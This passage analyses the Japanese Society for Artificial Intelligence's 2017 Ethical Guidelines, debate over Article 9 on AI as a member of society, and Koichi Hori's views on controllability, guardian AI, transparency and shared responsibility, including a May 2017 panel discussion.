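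Matsuo replied that Japanese culture tends to see AI as a partner, and mentioned Astro Boy and the myriad gods of Japanese tradition. He repeated that the article was meant to prompt discussion. Another panellist thought that AI needed legal personality. When Gal later asked whether an AI partner would have basic rights such as freedom of expression, panellists answered that it would deserve that right and would have to communicate with people to fulfil its responsibilities.

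The second objection is stronger, and the panellists largely conceded it. They were ready to grant an AI partner at least one right, but the Guidelines contain only its duties. An appeal to culture does not fill that gap or answer the point about accountability. Matsuo could fairly say that the article had produced exactly the argument he wanted, but this defends it better as a discussion topic than as a rule.

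*The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* objects on other grounds. It takes Article 9 to imply that the line between humans and AI as ethical subjects is porous and will disappear. It connects this with "technoanimism", the idea that the Japanese readily see a spirit in machines, though it also cites scholars who dispute that idea. It sees the references to science fiction as a way to interest the public while stressing the benefits of technology over the risks. The Japanese wording does not support the prediction that the line will disappear, because it sets a condition that may never be met, but Matsuo's remarks in May 2017 come closer to it. The study also found that the ministry's later guidelines dropped the idea that AI itself should follow the principles, even though several of the same experts took part.

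### Enforcement and present status

The English version of Matsuo's statement says there is "no pressing plan" to check papers or research against the Guidelines. The Korean translation published by JSAI is blunter and rules out any intention of building such a system. In the English version, the committee would reconsider if most of the public and most of the members wanted a practical procedure, while in the Korean it would be enough for many people or many members to want one.

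During the open discussion of May 2017, someone asked online whether the Guidelines would restrict research. The panellists said no, and that they wanted the Guidelines to prompt researchers to reflect on their own work. According to the 2023 study, this approach served to reassure members, and the committee treated a legitimate concern about researchers' views as a problem of communication. The criticism is fair but limited. Matsuo openly described the Guidelines as a statement of the obvious that would serve as a basis for dialogue, and a society that only wants to start a dialogue has little need for penalties, although this meant that members would face no consequence under the Guidelines for ignoring them.

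The Guidelines appear to be still in place in their original form. JSAI's notices from August 2018 to December 2019 and from August 2021 to June 2026 announce no revision. The earlier notices cover a new committee chair and a new award for work on the ethical, legal and social aspects of AI. The later ones include a message on large generative models in April 2023 and recommendations for the society's fortieth anniversary on 13 June 2026. The committee's website also lists the Guidelines in its menu. None of this formally confirms that they are in force.

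The committee returned to the subject of Article 9 in a special session at the May 2025 annual conference. Kurihara, Takeda and Hiroshi Nakagawa organised the session, *倫理委員会特別企画「2050年の人とAIのあるべき共生社会について考える」* (2025), on how people and AI should live together in 2050.

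## What Koichi Hori contributed and what he thought of AI guidelines

Koichi Hori was a senior member of the Ethics Committee but not its chair. He and eight others wrote the committee's joint article, which appeared in September 2016, when he was a professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Engineering. He had been president of JSAI in 2008 and 2009 and an adviser to the society since 2010, according to the author biographies in JSAI's journal.

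Hori received a doctorate in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 1984 and then spent four years at the National Institute of Japanese Literature. He returned in 1988, became a full professor in December 1997 and retired in March 2022 from the department of aeronautics and astronautics, according to the university's retirement notice.

### From creative tools to ethics

Hori had found it difficult to acquire the knowledge that a knowledge-processing system needs. He decided that researchers should help people create knowledge instead, and he then built systems that support creative work. In his biography in the journal, he wrote that he had studied AI as a tool for more creative work, but that AI no longer seemed likely to remain a mere tool, so he had recently become interested in ethics.

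He explained the change more fully in a 2016 essay in English, the fourth in a series for the magazine *5: Designing Media Ecology*. In the classic view of AI, a machine takes the place of a person, and intelligence sits either in a brain or in a machine. Hori preferred to think of AI as many "intelligence amplifiers", with intelligence spread across people, their tools and their surroundings. He had built many of these amplifiers without thinking much about ethics, and none of his users had raised an ethical question. But he expected amplifiers to spread through daily life in forms people would not notice, which would blur the line between human and machine intelligence. He therefore thought they might cause more serious ethical problems than machines that replace people.

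Hori was thinking about how to build AI responsibly before JSAI had a draft code. In *How should we advance the research and development of AI*, Hori (2015) set aside whether machines would ever surpass people and proposed some design principles. He later cited this article when he wrote about demands for transparent, explainable and controllable AI.

### Two doubts about guidelines

On 31 October 2016, Hori and Nishida attended the first meeting of a council on AI at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications as members, according to the ministry's minutes. JSAI's committee was still revising its draft code at the time. The council's subcommittee on development principles met on 8 November, with Hori as its technical adviser and Matsuo, Ema and Kurihara among its members, according to the subcommittee's minutes.

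Hori's slides for the October meeting started with eight principles that an earlier ministry group had proposed: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. He then questioned whether it still made sense to write guidelines when giant American companies were already ahead in research, development and commercial use. He also asked who was supposed to follow them, when, how and for which systems.

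Hori answered the second doubt by arguing that people would prefer AI that followed good guidelines, so such AI would survive in the market and its makers would profit. He wanted detailed guidelines that varied with a system's purpose, its technology and the setting in which people use it.

Hori himself gave a reason why this answer is weak. In the essay he attached to the slides, he discussed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's argument that an open market is the best way to give technology widespread human values. Hori was inclined to agree, but because a few giant firms dominated, he wondered whether the market was open at all. If it is not, customers cannot reward the makers who behave well, and his first doubt still applies. His remedy was "grass-root" technology that citizens could freely choose and use. He thought this was feasible because university researchers knew almost everything about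 how AI worked, while the big firms' advantages were their data and their ability to scale up simple methods. Those are large advantages, and he did not explain how citizens' networks would overcome them.

He was also uneasy about his place on a government committee, because his views implied that citizens, not governments, should determine AI ethics. He joked that he could have attended and called the committee meaningless, "but I am not so brave". He chose to submit opinions as a citizen and as a researcher.

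### Society inside the machine

The slides also contain a theory of how society accepts technology. Hori took it from social constructivism in the philosophy of technology, which holds that neither technology nor society determines the other. He held that social factors influence a technology from within, not from outside. He concluded that engineers should build systems whose internal specifications they can change as society's demands change.

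On how to decide what society wants, Hori distinguished majority voting from consensus, which aims for the agreement of everyone concerned. Because technology also affects people who are not yet born, he wanted to consider a hypothetical agreement with future generations. This is a very demanding standard, and JSAI's own committee had failed to agree on what AI ethics was. In the essay he was more relaxed, and hoped for several acceptable answers that people could choose from.

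Hori cited Debora Spar's book *Ruling the Waves*, which describes four phases of a new technology: invention, commercialisation, a chaotic rush of competitors, and finally rules. He argued that technology now moved so fast that society had to make rules during the first three phases, rather than wait for them to emerge by themselves.

### What he wanted guidelines to require

In the essay, Hori proposed four guidelines for AI systems:

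- Transparency: people should be able to see how a system works, or at least know its principles. Fewer black boxes make faults and malicious changes easier to find.
- Accountability: AI should be able to explain what it says and does, though not in every case.
- Traceability: people should be able to reconstruct what happened in an incident.
- Controllability: people should be able to keep control of AI. He called this the most important of the four.

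He tested the first two on examples. AlphaGo could not explain its moves, which was acceptable for a board game. But he imagined a networked toilet that uses data on a huge number of people to tell its user that he will die within a month. Publishing the source code would not help, because the toilet still could not explain why the user would die or how to avoid it. A collision-avoidance system has no time to explain its actions in an emergency, so he wanted explanations during design and after an accident.

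Controllability was a harder problem. On his slides Hori raised the objection that a technological singularity would be the point at which people lose control, and replied that they should still do whatever they could to avoid reaching that point. He doubted that people could directly control all the AI in society and suggested "guardian AI", which would watch other systems and intervene to prevent bad results. Each person could customise their own guardian, which he compared to more intelligent antivirus software. This puts a lot of trust in the guardians, which could fail or be misused like any other AI.

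### Who is responsible when the boundary blurs

In 2017 Hori gave the ministry a shorter set of slides, *AI 研究者の視点から* ("From the Viewpoint of an AI Researcher"). He argued that as the boundary between people and machines blurs, so does the boundary between their responsibilities. He thought a real solution would require people to reconsider what a human being is and what responsibility means, and to redesign society. Short of that, he wanted to discuss how to keep AI transparent, controllable and accountable. He ended by calling for discussion from the viewpoint of citizens.

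Hori developed the argument in a 2018 article for the ministry's journal, *人工知能として認識されない人工知能の埋め込まれる社会に向けて* ("Towards a Society with Embedded AI That Nobody Recognises as AI"). He wrote that nobody yet saw a clear way to put guidelines into practice, mainly because too few AI researchers cared deeply about ethics. He also argued that guidelines would not be enough even if everyone followed them, because individually sound systems can still produce unexpected results when they interact.

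His example was a refrigerator that sends data on its contents to a health service. The service calculates that the owner should eat more spinach but predicts that the owner would probably ignore advice, so it arranges for a supermarket to show that customer alone an advertisement for spinach. In the example, people who use the service turn out to be ill more often than people who do not. Everyone involved meant well, the service gave no orders, and the customer appeared to choose freely. Hori admitted that the example was contrived, but it shows why a rule against using AI with intent to harm, like the one in JSAI's Guidelines, would not cover such a case.

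Hori suggested that concepts such as responsibility, rights and free will might "liquefy", meaning that their boundaries would shift and they would blend into one another. He wanted a legal system that could divide responsibility among people, machines and data. He said he was partly concerned about developers, who might otherwise face new kinds of lawsuits and be unable to work with confidence. Such a system risks leaving people with little reason to be careful, because each would bear only a small share of the blame. Hori acknowledged that he had not proposed a concrete design.

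He had also become more doubtful about machines that explain themselves. He gave the example of an athlete with a prosthetic leg who sets a record. Asking the leg how much it contributed makes little sense, and someone would have to measure the athlete and the leg from outside. He therefore proposed separate systems to observe AI in society. He recognised that these systems might need observers of their own, or turn into state surveillance, and he favoured many grass-roots networks that would keep one another in check.

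In December 2018, participants at a G7 conference in Montreal discussed a paper on accountability in AI that Hori had written with five co-authors. The university's notice of his retirement lists a 2020 paper he published with K. Sekiguchi on a tool to help engineers design ethical AI. That work combined his older interest in tools for creative work with his newer interest in ethics.

### The open discussion of 24 May 2017

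Three months after JSAI published the Guidelines, the committee defended them at the annual conference in Nagoya. About half the audience came from outside the society. JSAI did not translate the panel discussion, and the English summary does not name most of the speakers. The fullest record is JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」（2017/5/24）* (2017).

Ema opened by distinguishing research ethics, AI ethics and ethical AI, a distinction borrowed from neuroethics. Research ethics covers the social responsibility and misconduct of researchers in any field. AI ethics covers the rules for developing AI and its effects on society. Ethical AI means AI that itself behaves morally, and trying to build it makes people reconsider what rights and autonomy are. In JSAI's English report of the talk, Ema places the Guidelines mostly under research ethics, with the exception of Article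 9, which belongs under ethical AI.

Gal praised the Guidelines for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, but she thought that expecting human accountability from machines could be a double standard. She also asked whether society should treat AI as an equal, a servant or something superior to humans.

Hori answered that the committee made no claim about that, because society as a whole had to agree on it. He read Article 9 as a question about what people would need to consider if someone built an AI that could become a member of society. He then asked Gal to explain the double standard, and she answered that the committee seemed to have overlooked AI's obligations. Hori had considered them in a 2016 essay, where he listed the rights and obligations of AI among seventeen common anxieties and suggested that people might have to share out these rights and obligations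 in a less clear-cut way. He does not seem to have mentioned this on the panel.

Other members gave their own reasons for Article 9. Nishida said he had pushed for it partly for practical reasons. He expected AI to soon make decisions about people's lives and property, in self-driving cars and in trading, but society's laws and customs had developed for dealings between humans, so he thought it would help to give AI a social or legal status, as companies have. Hase said the committee could not at present set a standard more ethical than humans, but might rewrite the article if AI became more ethical than people.

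The panel based its assurance that the Guidelines would not restrict research partly on their wording. Takeda explained that the board had changed "should" to "strive to" so that the articles would not be obligations. Nishida was less reassuring. He distinguished restrictions an institution imposes from those in a researcher's own mind, and thought that guidelines with no restraint at all would not be right either. Matsuo later recalled that the board had rejected the text once before approving it.

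The sharpest disagreement was over weapons. Someone had complained in a comment sent in beforehand that the Guidelines did not deal with dual use, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. Shiono asked whether researchers should have to think about autonomous weapons at all. Gal, who had worked on such weapons during military service in Israel, thought researchers should keep possible misuse in mind. She asked the engineers whether they should build something just because they could. Kurihara and Hattori said more or less that engineers would build what was possible, and should do it properly and look for good uses. Takeda said he would build it too, but that Kurihara's argument was probably an excuse, since nobody can be sure an invention will improve anything. He suggested that researchers might one day have to assess the social risks of their own work.

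Hori called Shiono's question a little crude and said people had to discuss military work separately for individuals, research communities, learned societies and Japan as a whole. He said he would never do military research himself, but that any technology could have military uses, and even a shogi program could help to plan a campaign. He thought the society could ask its members to provide correct information humbly, imagine possible misuse and try to prevent it. In his essay, he likewise wrote that one could neither totally reject nor totally accept AI in weapons, and he wanted international forums to discuss it. His personal position is clear, but it gives little help to a colleague who is offered military funding.

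### Hori's influence on the text

Hori took part in the committee's work from its first meeting, put his name to the joint article and defended the Guidelines in public. He also intended to influence the text. In his essay he said he hoped his views would become the basis of his submissions to both JSAI's committee and the ministry's. But there is no record of what he submitted to JSAI, and no source credits him with any article or phrase of the Guidelines.

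The article on safety, which the committee added after June 2016, is the part most likely to have come from Hori. It requires members to pay attention to controllability, the quality he considered most important and was arguing for in the same months. However, controllability was already on the ministry's list, and Matsuo and Ema also sat on the ministry's subcommittee, so any of the three could have brought it to JSAI. The new emphasis on learning from society also resembles Hori's call for citizens to have a say, though he was not the only one with that idea.

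The Guidelines leave out most of his other proposals. They do not require AI systems to be transparent, traceable or able to explain themselves. Ema's categories suggest that this is because Hori proposed rules for building AI, while the committee had mainly written rules for researchers' conduct.

Hori probably wasn't the source of Article 9, though he defended it. In his essay he considered putting ethics directly into AI, but thought guidelines on its basic structure and functions would work better. Article 9 also describes AI as a separate being that might join society, which is close to the classic view he had spent years arguing against.
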